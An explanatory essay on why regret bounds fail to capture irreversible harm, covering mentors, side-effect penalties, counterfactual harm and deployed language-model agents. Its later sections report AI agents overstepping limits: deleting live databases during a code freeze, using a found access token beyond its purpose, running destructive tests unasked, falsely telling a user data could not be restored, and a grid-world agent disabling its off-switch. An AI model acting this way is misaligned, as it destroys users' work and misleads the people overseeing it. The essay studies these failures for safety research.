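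These rates leave out a factor that depends on how bad an irreversible action can be. In the worst case, according to Plaut and colleagues, this factor makes both the regret and the number of roll-outs linear. A simulator can carry out the roll-outs without hurting anyone, but a second robot doing them in the real world may fall into the trap instead of the first.

Help can also come after a mistake. In *When to Ask for Help*, Xie, Tajwar and colleagues train simulated robots that call a person when they seem to be stuck. One robot arm has to put down a mug and may drop it out of reach. A learned detector estimates the probability that the robot can still get back to where it started. When this falls below 50%, the robot asks for a reset, and the person labels its recent states as reversible or irreversible.

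The person only has to label a few states, because every state after an irreversible one is irreversible too. To find the first irreversible state, the person can check the middle of the recording, then the middle of the half that contains the change, and so on. This takes about 17 labels for 100,000 steps. On the harder object-moving tasks, the robots needed only around 100 interventions in 3 million steps, up to 15 times fewer than with earlier methods.

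These figures measure human effort and don't show that the robot avoided accidents. The detector learns to recognize irreversible states because the robot enters some of them. In a maze task, once the agent judged itself stuck, it moved at random for the rest of the episode to collect more examples of such states. When Xie and colleagues removed this step, the agent learned less efficiently. All these states were irreversible only for the robot, since a person could put the mug back within reach, but a call for help would have come too late if the mug had broken.

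### When the mentor is wrong or absent

An agent that matches its mentor also matches the mentor's risk. If the mentor has a one-in-a-million chance of causing a catastrophe at each step, the chance of at least one catastrophe over a million steps is 63%, and an agent with zero regret may be just as dangerous. Plaut and colleagues say that high-stakes applications need a mentor who is almost always safe. They suggest it may be better to avoid the application if no such mentor exists.

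Kosoy's agent is even more sensitive to errors. It assumes that the mentor never enters a trap, so the true hypothesis gives such an action a probability of zero. If the mentor enters a trap once by accident, the agent permanently rules out the true hypothesis and may then treat other dangerous actions as safe.

Agents might learn to correct their mentors' answers. *A Query Is Not a Commitment* (2026) studies learners that incur a penalty for asking an expert and adjust the answers before using them. Its regret bound includes the losses from asking at the wrong time and from learning the corrections. The approach suits experts with consistent errors, such as a forecaster who always predicts temperatures two degrees too high. It is less suited to avoiding catastrophes, because the learner may find out that an answer was wrong only after the catastrophe has happened.

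The mentor also has to answer in time. In the model of Plaut and colleagues, the agent sees the mentor's answer before it acts, and the state does not change while it waits. But a car travelling at 30 metres per second covers 60 metres if its driver takes two seconds to respond. An agent controlling the car would need to recognise the danger early enough to allow for that delay, or have a safe way to wait.

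Liaw and Plaut expect that giving every deployed system a human supervisor may become impractical. Their agent has no mentor. It acts only when an input is within a certain distance of a familiar one and its data do not already show that acting is harmful. Otherwise, it abstains. Its regret is sublinear if the inputs are drawn independently from one fixed distribution and abstaining is harmless. Like the mentor-based rates, the bound gets much worse as the number of dimensions grows.

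### Dangers that look familiar

The familiarity test protects the agent only if it correctly identifies new situations. Plaut and colleagues assume that the test measures the distance between states perfectly, and they note that reliably detecting unfamiliar inputs is still a major open problem. Suppose a self-driving car that has learned to brake on wet roads meets black ice. If the car represents the two surfaces as nearly the same, the test classifies the ice as familiar and the car doesn't ask for help. A stricter threshold helps only if the car's representation distinguishes ice from water at all.

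Agents that use Bayesian beliefs to decide when to ask for help have a related problem. In *Approximate Universal Prediction under Interaction*, Suwandi (2026) studies what happens when a learned model replaces the ideal predictor in agents such as Ebtekar and Cohen's. Training keeps the model's average error small, but the remaining error can be concentrated in rare environments or after actions that were rare in training. An agent that plans with the model tends to choose the actions for which the model is too optimistic.

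Suppose the true environment has a prior probability of 1 in 1,000, and the agent visits some situations up to ten times as often as the training policy did. Suwandi's bound then allows the error in that environment to be about 10,000 times the training error. Errors of this order occur in some environments, so a better proof could not rule them out in general.

A designer can compensate by making the agent defer earlier. Suwandi derives a cautious threshold at which the approximate agent never skips a deferral that the ideal agent would make. But the approximate agent can defer whenever the ideal agent would and still cause an event that the ideal agent would avoid, because the two may choose different actions when they are in control.

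### How the mentor learned

Like logged data, a mentor's knowledge may come from earlier accidents. It can still prevent much harm, because thousands of agents can learn from one past accident instead of each having to repeat it.

Knowledge of danger can be gained without a catastrophe. Cohen and colleagues compare mentoring to raising children. Parents try to keep a child's surroundings safe enough that exploring may break an arm but not a neck, until the child can judge which unknown risks to avoid. Plaut and colleagues mention someone who becomes more careful with food after serious but nonfatal food poisoning. Their model does not include this kind of learning, which they leave for future work.

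A mentor cannot help if nobody has any information about an action. If the mentor in Kosoy's two environments doesn't know which action leads to the trap either, the agent and the mentor together are in the same position as an agent alone, and Kosoy's argument applies to the pair.

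## When do reward and regret fail to measure harm?

Mentors, safe defaults and safety limits help an agent avoid outcomes that somebody already knows to be bad. The theorem of Jaksch and colleagues doesn't specify which outcomes are bad. Its rewards are numbers between 0 and 1, which can represent almost anything.

### A stopped machine or a patient in pain

In the hard example from the proof, the agent earns 0 in one kind of state and 1 in the other. The 0 could mean that a factory machine has stopped and the agent's actions are different ways of restarting it, or that a patient is in pain and the actions are different ways of easing it. The proof is the same in both cases. In the run of 4,000 steps, the best policy leaves the machine idle or the patient in pain for about 1,956 steps, and a learner adds at least 16 more.

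Regret also leaves out nearly all of the patient's suffering. An agent that never finds the better action leaves the patient in pain for about 2,000 steps, but its regret is only 44, because even the best policy would have left the patient in pain for almost as long.

Regret also stays the same if a designer adds a fixed amount to every reward. Scoring pain as −1 and comfort as 0, instead of 0 and 1, lowers the agent's total and the optimal total equally. Regret therefore doesn't distinguish between making someone worse off and failing to make them better off. *A Causal Analysis of Harm* (Beckers, Chockler and Halpern, 2022) treats this distinction as a central challenge in defining harm. In one of its examples, Batman considers giving Robin a set of golf clubs but keeps them. Few people would say this harms Robin. But if a set is worth a reward of 1 and the optimal policy would have given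 it to Robin, keeping it adds 1 to the regret, just as stealing a set from Robin would.

### Low regret with harm, and high regret without it

An agent can have zero regret and still do damage if its reward function leaves the damage out. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, describe an agent that has to get from one place to another as quickly as possible, with a vase in the way. The agent has no regret if it walks straight through the vase, but going around it takes two extra steps and so incurs regret.

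They also tested a similar problem in a simulated grid. The agent earned 50 points for reaching a goal and lost 1 for each move. On the shortest path, it pushed a box into a corner from which nobody could retrieve it. A slightly longer path avoided this. A second score, hidden from the agent, measured how well its behaviour matched the designer's wishes. An ordinary learner found the shortest path and so earned the highest reward, but its hidden score was 0 on a scale where the safe path scored 1.

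Better learning can't solve the problem of a reward that fails to measure harm. *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans, 2021) defines negative side effects as those that would remain even if an oracle supplied the optimal policy for the given reward. *Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) points out that safe exploration prevents irrecoverable mistakes during training, but that an agent with the wrong objective can still end up with an arbitrarily bad policy.

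High regret doesn't imply damage. If the robot vacuum cleaner waits in the hall for 1,000 steps, its regret is about 500, and the only consequence is a dusty floor. A robot that spends those steps knocking books off the shelves has the same regret, because its reward depends only on how much floor it sweeps.

### Regret from the agent's own position

Regret also depends on where the comparison with the optimal policy starts. Suppose the sofa has no way out and the robot gets stuck there on its first step. The robot earns nothing over 1,000 steps, while an optimal policy earns 500 on its own run through the flat. Under Jaksch and colleagues' definition, the regret is 500.

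Other definitions of regret compare the agent with the best policy in the states the agent itself visits. In the living room, the robot could have earned 0.5 by sweeping the open floor, so its regret after one step is 0.5. No policy earns anything under the sofa, so the robot's regret is still 0.5 after a million steps.

Jaksch and colleagues discuss this difference in a footnote, contrasting their definition with an earlier one by Strehl and Littman, which measures regret along the learner's own path and gives later rewards less weight. If only the next reward counts, any policy that maximises it has zero regret under the earlier definition, even if it never reaches the states with the best rewards. In the flat, a robot in the hall earns nothing on its next step whatever it does, so it could stay there forever with zero regret under that definition, while losing 0.5 per step compared with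 the optimal policy's path.

Asymptotic optimality and the episodic regret that Kosoy criticises both fail to penalise an agent for falling into a trap, and they fail in the same way. Plaut and colleagues explain that standard online learning rules out catastrophe by definition, because rewards are bounded and the agent and the optimal policy face the same sequence of states.

Low regret of this kind is therefore no evidence that an agent has avoided permanent damage. The stricter definition includes the lasting loss from a trap, but only as lost reward. If the robot also injures the owner's cat when it gets stuck, its regret is still 500 because the reward doesn't account for the injury.

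### Averages, expectations and totals

A single finite loss has no effect on long-run average reward, even if the reward function includes it, because the average covers an endless run. Suppose a self-driving taxi receives a reward of 1 per trip, and a crash in its first week reduces its total reward by 1,000. Its long-run average is still 1 if it receives the full reward on every later trip. Total regret includes the crash, but regret per trip falls to 0.001 after a million trips.

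The guarantees for learning algorithms allow very large losses of this kind. Jaksch and colleagues give a formula for how many steps UCRL2 must run before its regret per step is guaranteed to be small. With ten states, ten actions, a diameter of 40 and a failure probability of 5%, the formula gives about $1.4 \times 10^{15}$ steps for a regret of 0.01 per step. Total regret could then reach $1.4 \times 10^{13}$, and the guarantee doesn't limit how much of it falls on any one person.

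A policy can also cause severe harm with zero regret, because regret compares expected rewards. Suppose a delivery drone receives a reward of 1 per flight, minus 0.02 for the extra time if it takes the slow route. On the fast route, it has a 1 in 100,000 chance of crashing into a crowd, which the designer has scored as −1,000. The average reward per flight is 0.99 on the fast route and 0.98 on the slow one, so the optimal policy always takes the fast route. Over a million flights, that policy causes about ten crashes and has zero regret, while always taking the slow route causes no crashes and has a regret of 10,000.

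The problem here is partly the score the designer gave a crash. Any score below −2,000 would have made the slow route optimal. But the designer has to choose the score before anyone has seen a crash, and there is about a 90% chance that the first 10,000 fast flights include none.

Finally, total reward can offset one person's injury with other people's gains. If a hospital's scheduling program can make 1,000 patients slightly more comfortable, at a benefit of 0.2 each, by leaving one patient unattended who then suffers an injury scored as −100, the total rises by 100. The optimal policy leaves that patient unattended, and a program that attends to every patient has a regret of 100. The injured patient is harmed even if the trade is justified, as some people would argue.

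### Very large penalties

Giving injuries an enormous negative reward would deter an agent that knew the odds, but it would leave an agent that is still learning them with a much weaker guarantee. In the drone example, a penalty of a million per crash would stop any agent that knew the odds from taking the fast route. The guarantee weakens for a learning agent because, as Jaksch and colleagues note, all their bounds grow by a factor of $r_{\max} - r_{\min}$ if rewards lie between $r_{\min}$ and $r_{\max}$ instead of 0 and 1.

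If the lowest reward is −1,000,000, UCRL2's regret bound in the ten-state example falls below 1 per step only after about $10^{23}$ steps, instead of $5 \times 10^{10}$. At a billion steps per second, that would take more than three million years. Even then, a regret of 1 per step would be compatible with one injury per million steps.

If the penalty is small, the optimal policy may involve injuries in exchange for other rewards, but a large penalty makes the regret bound almost uninformative about any realistic run. A large penalty can still make an agent cautious in practice, as in the design by Ebtekar and Cohen, but the safety then comes from the agent's prior and its mentor, not from the regret bound.

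### Limits on cost and risk

A constrained MDP can set a separate limit on harm, which the agent may not exceed for any amount of reward. Krakovna and colleagues agree that this works well when the designer knows exactly what the agent must avoid.

A general rule is harder to write. For example, a constraint against irreversible change would protect the vase, but it would also stop a cooking robot from making an omelette, because the robot can't unbreak the eggs. Krakovna and colleagues point out that no reward for the omelette would override the constraint. A list of specific prohibitions would avoid this problem, but Turner and colleagues doubt that designers can list all the relevant ones.

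Another approach keeps a single objective but penalises risk, for example by subtracting a multiple $\lambda$ of the variance from the expected reward. This can reduce harm. In the statistical model of the drug aripiprazole in *Counterfactual harm* (Richens, Beard and Thompson, 2022), effects vary more at higher doses, so a penalty on variance favours lower doses, which are also less harmful.

But variance and harm can also come apart. Richens and colleagues give the example of Alice, who has invested $80 and can expect a return of $100, with a standard deviation of $100. Her AI assistant can multiply the investment by up to 20, make a clever trade that adds a certain $10, or cancel the investment and return the $80. With $\lambda = 0.004$, the options score as follows:

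| Action | Expected return | Variance penalty | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the investment alone | 100 | 40 | 60 |
| Multiply it by 1.25, the best multiple | 125 | 62.5 | 62.5 |
| Add a certain $10 | 110 | 40 | 70 |
| Cancel it | 80 | 0 | 80 |

The assistant cancels the investment, which leaves Alice $20 worse off on average than if it had done nothing. Richens and colleagues show that the assistant never chooses the clever trade, whatever the value of $\lambda$, although the trade makes Alice better off in every case. The penalty counts market fluctuations as if the assistant had caused them.

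Risk penalties also depend on the reward function. Krakovna and colleagues note that these penalties can keep an agent out of low-reward states, such as being trapped or damaged, but do not discourage it from damaging its surroundings if the reward function leaves that damage out.

### Penalties for side effects

Other researchers have tried to penalise damage without having to list it. They subtract a penalty from the agent's reward for how far the current state $s_t$ departs from a baseline state $s'_t$, such as the state the world would be in if the agent had done nothing. Krakovna and colleagues measure the departure by relative reachability:

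$$d(s_t; s'_t) = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{S}|}\sum_{s}\max\{R(s'_t;s)-R(s_t;s),\,0\}.$$

$|\mathcal{S}|$ is the number of states, and $R(x;s)$ measures how easily the agent can reach state $s$ from $x$. In the simplest version, $R(x;s)$ is the highest probability of ever getting there. The penalty is the average loss of access to other states.

In the grid with the box, this measure led the agent to take the longer path. A simpler measure, which checked only whether the agent could get back to the baseline state, failed because pushing the box was irreversible on both paths. Both therefore incurred the maximum penalty, although only one left the box in the corner for good. However, the researchers used the hidden score to choose the weight of the penalty, and a designer who could calculate that score in the real world could use it as the reward instead.

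Counting states is also an odd way to measure damage. Suppose a room contains 100 vases that can each be whole or broken, and the agent can move around freely. Breaking one vase makes half of all states unreachable, those in which that vase is whole, so the penalty is 0.5. Breaking a second removes half of the rest and adds 0.25. After ten broken vases, the penalty is above 0.999, and breaking the other 90 adds less than 0.001. Krakovna and colleagues suggest giving some states more weight than others, but somebody has to choose the weights.

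A more fundamental problem is that the measure penalizes lost access to states, which isn't the same as harm. If a robot breaks someone's arm and the arm heals completely, every earlier state may be reachable again, and the simplest version of the measure gives no penalty in the end. Conversely, eating a meal is irreversible but usually welcome.

The choice of baseline can also cause problems. In a simulated sushi restaurant, where the baseline was the starting state, the agent took a dish off a conveyor belt before it reached a hungry customer, because the starting state would have become unreachable once the customer ate the dish. In another test, the agent earned a reward for rescuing a vase that was about to fall off a belt. When the baseline was a world in which the agent had never acted, some versions of the agent collected the reward and then put the vase back on the belt, so it broke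 as it would have without the agent.

Krakovna and colleagues avoid both results by comparing each action with doing nothing at that step only. But they acknowledge that this comparison fails when the agent is driving a car on a winding road. Doing nothing at any moment would lead to a crash, so the agent receives no penalty for spilling coffee in the car, because the spill adds nothing to the damage the crash would cause.

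Attainable utility preservation, the method of Turner and colleagues, replaces access to states with the ability to achieve other goals. The designer gives the agent a set of auxiliary reward functions. For each one, $Q_i(s,a)$ is the most discounted reward that the agent could still collect after taking action $a$ in state $s$. With $\varnothing$ for doing nothing, the agent's new reward is

$$R_{\text{AUP}}(s,a) = R(s,a) - \lambda\,\frac{\sum_i |Q_i(s,a)-Q_i(s,\varnothing)|}{\sum_i Q_i(s,\varnothing)} .$$

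Turner and colleagues treat reward design as a game over several rounds, in which the designers correct the reward function whenever they notice a mistake. The agent should have low regret over the whole game under the correct reward function, which nobody has written down yet. If the agent breaks expensive equipment in the first round, correcting the reward function afterwards won't repair it. An agent that keeps many other goals achievable will probably keep the correct one achievable too.

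They tested this in five small grid worlds. The full method got the best outcome in all five, whereas an ordinary learner pushed a crate into a corner, bumped into a person and disabled its own off-switch. The auxiliary rewards were random, and as few as five were enough. But the successful agent planned with a perfect model of each world, and a version that learned without a model still disabled the off-switch. The method also depends on choosing a suitable weight $\lambda$. Reaching the goal ended the run, so the agent could no longer pursue any other goal, and its reward for succeeding was therefore $1-\lambda$. When $\lambda$ was above 1, the agent never went to the goal.

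Lindner and colleagues describe an agent that opens the front door to go shopping. If it leaves the door open, the wind will knock over a vase. Under the method's step-by-step comparison, the agent receives the penalty for the broken vase as soon as it opens the door. Closing the door afterward doesn't reduce that penalty, so the agent has no reason to close it.

The penalty also applies to any change in the agent's abilities, including improvements. Turner and colleagues chose this because an agent that avoids being switched off becomes better able to achieve almost any goal. But a measure that ignores whether a change is good or bad can make an agent choose the worse one. In another example by Lindner and colleagues, a penalty on the total mass of waste may lead a chemical plant's controller to choose a process that releases a little poison over one that releases more oxygen. The designer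 could pick auxiliary goals that reflect which changes matter, but would then face the original problem of specifying those values correctly.

*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) describes how to adjust $\lambda$ while the agent runs, with guarantees on the long-run rate of undesirable outcomes. Because these guarantees apply to an average, they still allow some undesirable outcomes, any of which could be permanent.

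### What would have happened otherwise?

Richens and colleagues define harm more directly, by comparing what happened to a person with what would have happened if the agent had taken some default action. For action $a$ in circumstances $x$ with outcome $y$, the harm is

$$h(a,x,y) = \sum_{y^*} P(Y_{\bar a}=y^* \mid a,x,y)\,\max\{0,\;U(\bar a,x,y^*)-U(a,x,y)\},$$

where $\bar a$ is the default action, $y^*$ is an outcome it could have led to, and $U$ is the person's utility. The maximum means that only cases in which the person would have been better off count. The benefit is the same formula with the two utilities swapped.

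They illustrate the definition with a disease that kills half of untreated patients. Treatment 1 cures 60% of patients and does nothing for the rest. Treatment 2 cures 80% and kills the other 20%. For 1,000 patients, with no treatment as the default, the expected results are:

| | Treatment 1 | Treatment 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Patients who survive | 800 | 800 |
| Patients who survive only because of the treatment | 300 | 400 |
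| Patients who die only because of the treatment | 0 | 100 |

An agent whose reward is the number of survivors has the same regret with either treatment. Richens and colleagues prove more generally that an action's expected utility, compared with the default, equals its expected benefit minus its expected harm. An agent that maximises expected utility will therefore accept any amount of extra harm for an equal amount of extra benefit. They propose subtracting the harm a second time, multiplied by a number that sets how strongly the agent should avoid it. If that number is positive, the agent prefers treatment 1.

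The extra term can greatly reduce harm with little loss of benefit. In the aripiprazole model, a dose slightly below the most effective one reduces expected harm by 90% but the benefit of treatment by only 2%.

But nobody can observe the same patient both with and without treatment, so survival rates alone don't determine the harm. The 200 patients who die under treatment 2 might all have died without it, or all have lived. The figure of 100 comes from a causal model in which the treatment is equally likely to kill a patient who would have lived and one who would have died. Without such a model, Richens and colleagues can only give an upper limit on the harm.

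The choice of default action is just as important. Beckers and colleagues imagine a doctor who prescribes the standard medicine to a patient with a very rare allergy, and the patient's reaction is far worse than the original illness. If the default is to follow clinical guidelines, the formula compares the doctor's action with itself and gives a harm of zero. Most people would say the medicine harmed the patient, even if the doctor did nothing wrong.

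The comparison can also fail when something else would have done the same damage. In another example from Richens and colleagues, a military drone bombs a refugee camp that a rebel group was about to destroy. The refugees would have died anyway, so the simple formula gives zero harm. They handle such cases by holding the other attacker's behaviour fixed and counting only the action's direct effect. This gives the expected answer here, but someone has to decide when to count only direct effects. In their example of shooting a prisoner to spare them death by torture, many people would also want to count the indirect effect.

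Beckers and colleagues use a default level of well-being instead of a default action. Roughly, an action harms a person if it causes an outcome below that level when an alternative would have led to a better one. The doctor's prescription counts as harmful because the patient ends up far below the level of health a patient can expect. But people can disagree about the level. By this definition, a customer who leaves no tip harms a waiter in the United States, but not in a country where waiters don't expect one. Richens and colleagues reply that the definition can label harmless actions as harmful and is too hard to compute for large models.

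Both definitions also start from the utility of the person affected. If the designer describes the owner's utility as the amount of swept floor, a robot that gets stuck under the sofa counts as harmful, but one that breaks a vase does not.

### Could a better reward function include every harm?

Perhaps poor reward functions cause all of these failures. If the reward accounted for every vase, every patient and every degree of pain, low regret would mean that the agent had done little avoidable harm.

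Penalizing harm in the reward can work in a narrow, well-understood environment. The designer of the medical agent could deduct extra reward for each death after treatment 2, and the agent would then choose treatment 1. Lindner and colleagues explain why this is difficult elsewhere. They divide a reward function into one part for the task and another for how the agent should treat its surroundings. The task is usually easy to describe, but the second part has to cover everything that could go wrong. It would also need a number for how bad each outcome is, including accidents nobody has seen yet, and for how much one person's injury weighs against another's comfort.

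Richens and colleagues prove that even a carefully corrected reward can fail when the environment changes. Suppose the two treatments swap their effects in a new group of patients, so that treatment 1 now kills 20% of patients and treatment 2 kills nobody. The survival rates are the same as before. The agent still loses extra reward for deaths after treatment 2, so it continues to choose treatment 1, which is now harmful. Retraining on the new patients doesn't help, because the fault is in the reward.

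The theorem covers every objective that depends only on the circumstances, the action and the outcome, as long as the person's preferences depend to some degree on the outcome. For each such objective, some change in the environment may lead the agent to choose an action even though another is less harmful and at least as good for the person. The theorem doesn't show that such a change is likely, and designers who notice it can correct the reward again, though some patients may have died by then.

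A reward could also depend directly on what caused an outcome. If a pathologist recorded which patients had died of their treatment, the agent could lose reward for exactly those deaths. But the pathologist would have to work out what would have happened without the treatment, which is the same judgement that counterfactual harm requires.

A complete reward function would also have to score deaths and dusty floors on a single scale. Its range would be very wide, and because the regret bounds grow in proportion to that range, they would guarantee very little on any run of realistic length.

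## How well does the theory describe agents now in use?

The agent in the theorem of Jaksch and colleagues starts without knowing what any action does and revises its policy throughout one continuous run. Most AI agents in use in late 2026 run on language models, which are programs trained on large amounts of text that can run commands, edit files and browse the web. A language model's behaviour depends on its weights, the billions of numbers its developer adjusts during training. In most products, these weights don't change as the agent completes tasks.

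### Where the trial and error happens

A coding agent goes through most of its trial and error before customers use it. OpenAI's *Addendum to o3 and o4-mini system card* (2025) describes training codex-1, the model behind an early coding agent, with reinforcement learning on real-world coding tasks in a variety of environments. Developers usually simulate such environments. In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues explain that this works well for coding because a computer is much easier to simulate than a robot's surroundings, though the person giving the instructions is the hardest part to simulate.

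Companies rarely change an agent's weights after release. In *Learning on the Job*, Tablan, Taylor and Bernhem (2026) explain that retraining needs costly infrastructure, can erase earlier skills and requires new safety tests. An agent that works out a difficult request today therefore has to work it out again when the same request comes back tomorrow. If it fails at some kind of request, it fails at the same rate in its thousandth task as in its first, so its regret grows linearly, much faster than the theorem's $\sqrt{T}$.

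Some agents keep notes instead. Tablan and colleagues tested this by giving an agent four attempts at each of 97 tasks with simulated bank customers. After every attempt, the model could write a short rule into an external memory and look it up later. Mistral Large's success rate was 1.6 times as high as without a memory when it was told only whether it had succeeded, and 2.6 times as high when it also received the correct solution after a failure. With corrections, the success rate of a stronger model, Claude Sonnet 5, rose from 24.8% to 39.7%.

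The test made learning fairly easy because it repeated the same tasks, and the memory could contain their solutions. The researchers also work for the company that makes the memory system. Like any learning from experience, such a memory is weak against permanent errors because it records a danger only after an attempt has gone wrong. It can't help the first agent that deletes a database, although it may help others that share the memory.

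Machines in the physical world mostly learn before deployment too. Behdin, Roice and Mesbahi (2026), in *Position*, call this approach "train-then-fix". Their examples include systems that steered balloons in the stratosphere and controlled tokamaks, which are experimental fusion reactors. Developers trained both extensively before deployment, when a policy could lose control of a simulated reactor without damaging anything, and then left the policies unchanged.

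Simulation doesn't eliminate the need for real trials. Behdin and colleagues note that policies from simulation often fail on physical robots, because friction, mass and wear are hard to model precisely. Better methods have greatly reduced the real practice needed, in one case from 580,000 grasping attempts to 5,000. At one attempt per minute, that cuts the time from 13 months to three and a half days.

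A few products do learn from live use. Since 2021, the ride-hailing company Lyft has used an algorithm that learns from live results as it matches drivers with passengers. Each match moves a driver and so changes which matches are possible next, but a driver who ends up in the wrong part of town can drive back. Cursor, a company that makes programming tools, updates its code-completion system about every two hours. Programmers can ignore a bad suggestion. These systems resemble the theorem's learner more than most agents in use do, and they work in settings where a typical mistake does little harm and is easy to undo.

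Cursor also retrains Composer, a coding agent that can change users' files, in this way. Jackson and colleagues describe a cycle of about five hours in which Cursor collects billions of tokens (pieces of text) from real sessions, converts users' reactions into rewards, adjusts the weights and tests the new version before releasing it. In one comparison, the retrained version's edits stayed in users' code 2.28% more often, and users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied replies. The weights still don't change during a session, even after the agent makes a mistake.

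### Exploring within a task

An agent with fixed weights can still explore. It rereads its earlier commands and their results before choosing the next step, so it can learn from them until the task ends. OpenAI trained codex-1 to keep running tests until they pass. A typical coding agent runs a program, reads the error message, changes a line and tries again. Each failure takes a few seconds, and the agent can reverse the edit. These conditions are close to the hard environment in the theorem's proof, where the agent loses reward through many small delays.

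Unlike the theorem's learner, a language model can usually predict what an action will do without trying it. For example, its training data includes manuals, from which it can learn that certain commands erase a folder. UCRL2, the optimistic algorithm of Jaksch and colleagues, would erase a folder in case this brought a high reward. Kosoy's argument about traps also assumes that the agent has no information about its actions, but a language model starts with a great deal.

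But an agent can't learn local facts from a manual, such as whether a particular folder contains the only copy of someone's work. It may act on a guess without checking.

Models have also become much better at handling unfamiliar problems. ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark meant to test reasoning in situations that a model has not met before. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, scored 66% on it with the benchmark's standard tools and 99.9% with better ones, while its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, had scored 7.8% (Fortune, 2026). These scores don't measure how much damage a model might do while solving a problem.

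### States and rewards that keep changing

The theorem's assumption of a modest number of states also fails. If each file in a folder of 48,000 is either present or missing, the folder has $2^{48{,}000}$ possible states, a number with more than 14,000 digits. The theorem covers only runs with more steps than there are states, so it sets no lower bound on the loss in any run a real agent could complete there.

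Behdin and colleagues argue that an agent can rarely reset a real environment or return to an earlier state. They prefer a model in which the environment's response depends on the entire history of the agent's actions and observations. In this model no history can occur twice, so every action is irreversible, even saving a file. To distinguish saving a file from losing a database, a designer has to decide which features of the situation matter. That decision depends on what people value as well as on how the environment works.

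The theorem also assumes a fixed reward that the agent observes after each step. A deployed language model often receives no reward at all. It has to work out what the user wants from written instructions, which the user may change at any time. For example, when a software team begins a "code freeze", a period in which it allows no changes to its code, an edit that was welcome the day before is forbidden, although its effect on the program is the same. Behdin and colleagues give such changing goals as one reason deployed agents need to keep learning.

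### Deleted databases and lost files

In most of the best-documented accidents, the agent was mistaken about what it was deleting or disregarded an instruction. The agents in the best-documented accidents were not deleting things to find out what deletion does.

In July 2025, a coding agent from Replit deleted the live database of the entrepreneur Jason Lemkin, even though he had declared a code freeze. According to SFist (2025), the agent also disregarded a directive to "always show all proposed changes before implementing". The agent told Lemkin that it had "panicked", but a language model's explanation of its own behaviour is weak evidence about the cause. Nothing in the accounts indicates that the agent was experimenting.

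The agent also told Lemkin that restoring an earlier version was impossible. In posts reproduced by LatestLY, Lemkin reports that the restoration worked. The loss was therefore recoverable, but it could have become permanent if Lemkin had believed the agent and given up.

Another agent deleted a database at the company PocketOS in April 2026. *The Nine-Second Database Deletion* (Vaughan, 2026) recounts that the agent first ran into a routine login error in a staging environment, which is a rehearsal version of a live system. It should have told its operator, but instead it searched the code for a fix and found an access token for Railway, a hosting company. The token was meant for managing domain names but carried unrestricted authority. Railway later restored the data from internal backups that it did not advertise to customers.

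The PocketOS agent was exploring in the sense that it was looking for something that would work. But it already had a safe option, which was to report the error and wait. Worst-case regret theory doesn't explain why it chose a riskier one.

In July 2026, several users of GPT-5.6 lost files on their own computers. Willison (2026) quotes the explanation from Thibault Sottiaux, who leads work on OpenAI's coding agent Codex. The model tried to change HOME, a setting that usually holds the location of the user's personal folder, to point to a temporary folder, and then deleted the personal folder by mistake. The Decoder reports that OpenAI found "a handful" of such cases and that two developers had complained of irreversible losses.

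Another loss from the same month more closely resembles exploration. *The Agentic Blast Radius* (Vaughan, 2026) reports that the developer Bruno Lemos lost a production database after GPT-5.6 Sol ran what it called "destructive integration tests" without being asked. Integration tests check whether the parts of a program work together, and destructive ones erase or overwrite data. The agent may well have run the tests to find out whether the software worked, but it could have found this out from a copy of the database without losing the data.

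Agents running on Anthropic's Claude models have made similar mistakes:

- In July 2026, Claude Opus 5 mistook a live database for the test version and destroyed it. According to Antipov (2026), in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я»*, backups restored only part of the data.
- In September 2026, Claude Code deleted about 48,000 project files in 103 seconds, although its instructions allowed it to change only a test copy. Cross (2026), in *Claude Deleted Files Including a Professor's Law Notes*, explains that a link on the computer led from the test copy to the real files.
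- In November 2026, Claude was supposed to renumber pages for William Baude, a law professor at the University of Chicago. It deleted his syllabus and a year of lecture notes, which he recovered from the version history kept by the storage service Dropbox.

Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release* describes an agent that had access to a production server and deleted a finished season, erasing months of work.

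These cases can't show how common such accidents are, because people rarely publish reports of agents deleting files correctly. Fixed weights make one kind of accident more likely to recur. In the theory, an agent that survives a harmful mistake can avoid repeating it. But the model behind the HOME mistake had the same weights for every user, and one user's loss didn't change them, so the next user's agent learned nothing from it.

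### Measuring destructive actions

Ordinary benchmarks reveal little about the risk of irreversible harm. *Flaws in the LLM Automation Narrative* (2026) criticises tests that score each task only as a success or failure, because they count deleting a production database the same as misspelling a command. Model developers have therefore built separate tests for it.

A request as simple as "clean the folder" can lead a coding model to issue a destructive command. OpenAI found that its coding models were more likely to attempt destructive actions when they encountered changes the user had made during the task. The *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) explains that the company added a simulated user to training who made conflicting edits, and rewarded the model for leaving those edits alone. OpenAI then tested whether the model preserved users' changes and avoided destructive commands.

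OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a broader test in realistic workplace programs for email, messaging, sales and project management. OpenAI made the tasks deliberately treacherous, with ambiguous instructions, similar-looking files and complicated permissions, but always left a safe way to finish. It ran each model with and without a confirmation policy, a set of written instructions on when to stop and ask the user for approval. The table gives the share of unwanted outcomes:

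| Outcome | GPT-5.6 Sol, without policy | GPT-5.6 Sol, with policy | GPT-6 Astra, without policy | GPT-6 Astra, with policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any unwanted outcome | 18.8% | 8.0% | 3.4% | 3.0% |
| Destructive action | 2.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Service disruption | 0.8% | 1.0% | 0.0% | 0.3% |
| Unauthorised transaction | 38.0% | 7.4% | 6.8% | 4.3% |
| Data exfiltration | 14.1% | 8.8% | 4.3% | 4.5% |
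| Unauthorised message to outsiders | 12.9% | 8.4% | 1.7% | 1.4% |

GPT-5.6 Sol took no destructive actions in this test when it had the confirmation policy, which is the default for users. But in July, users of the same model lost their files after giving a coding agent full access to their computers. The test covered office programs, so its 0.0% rate is weak evidence of how often the model takes destructive actions as a coding agent with full access.

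OpenAI also estimated how often its models misbehave in ordinary coding work. It took 54,218 past tasks by its own employees, kept each conversation up to the last turn and had each model write a new ending. Another model simulated the computer's responses, and an automated monitor rated each result from 0 to 4. Level 3 means behaviour that a reasonable user would probably not expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting cloud data without approval or switching off a monitoring system.

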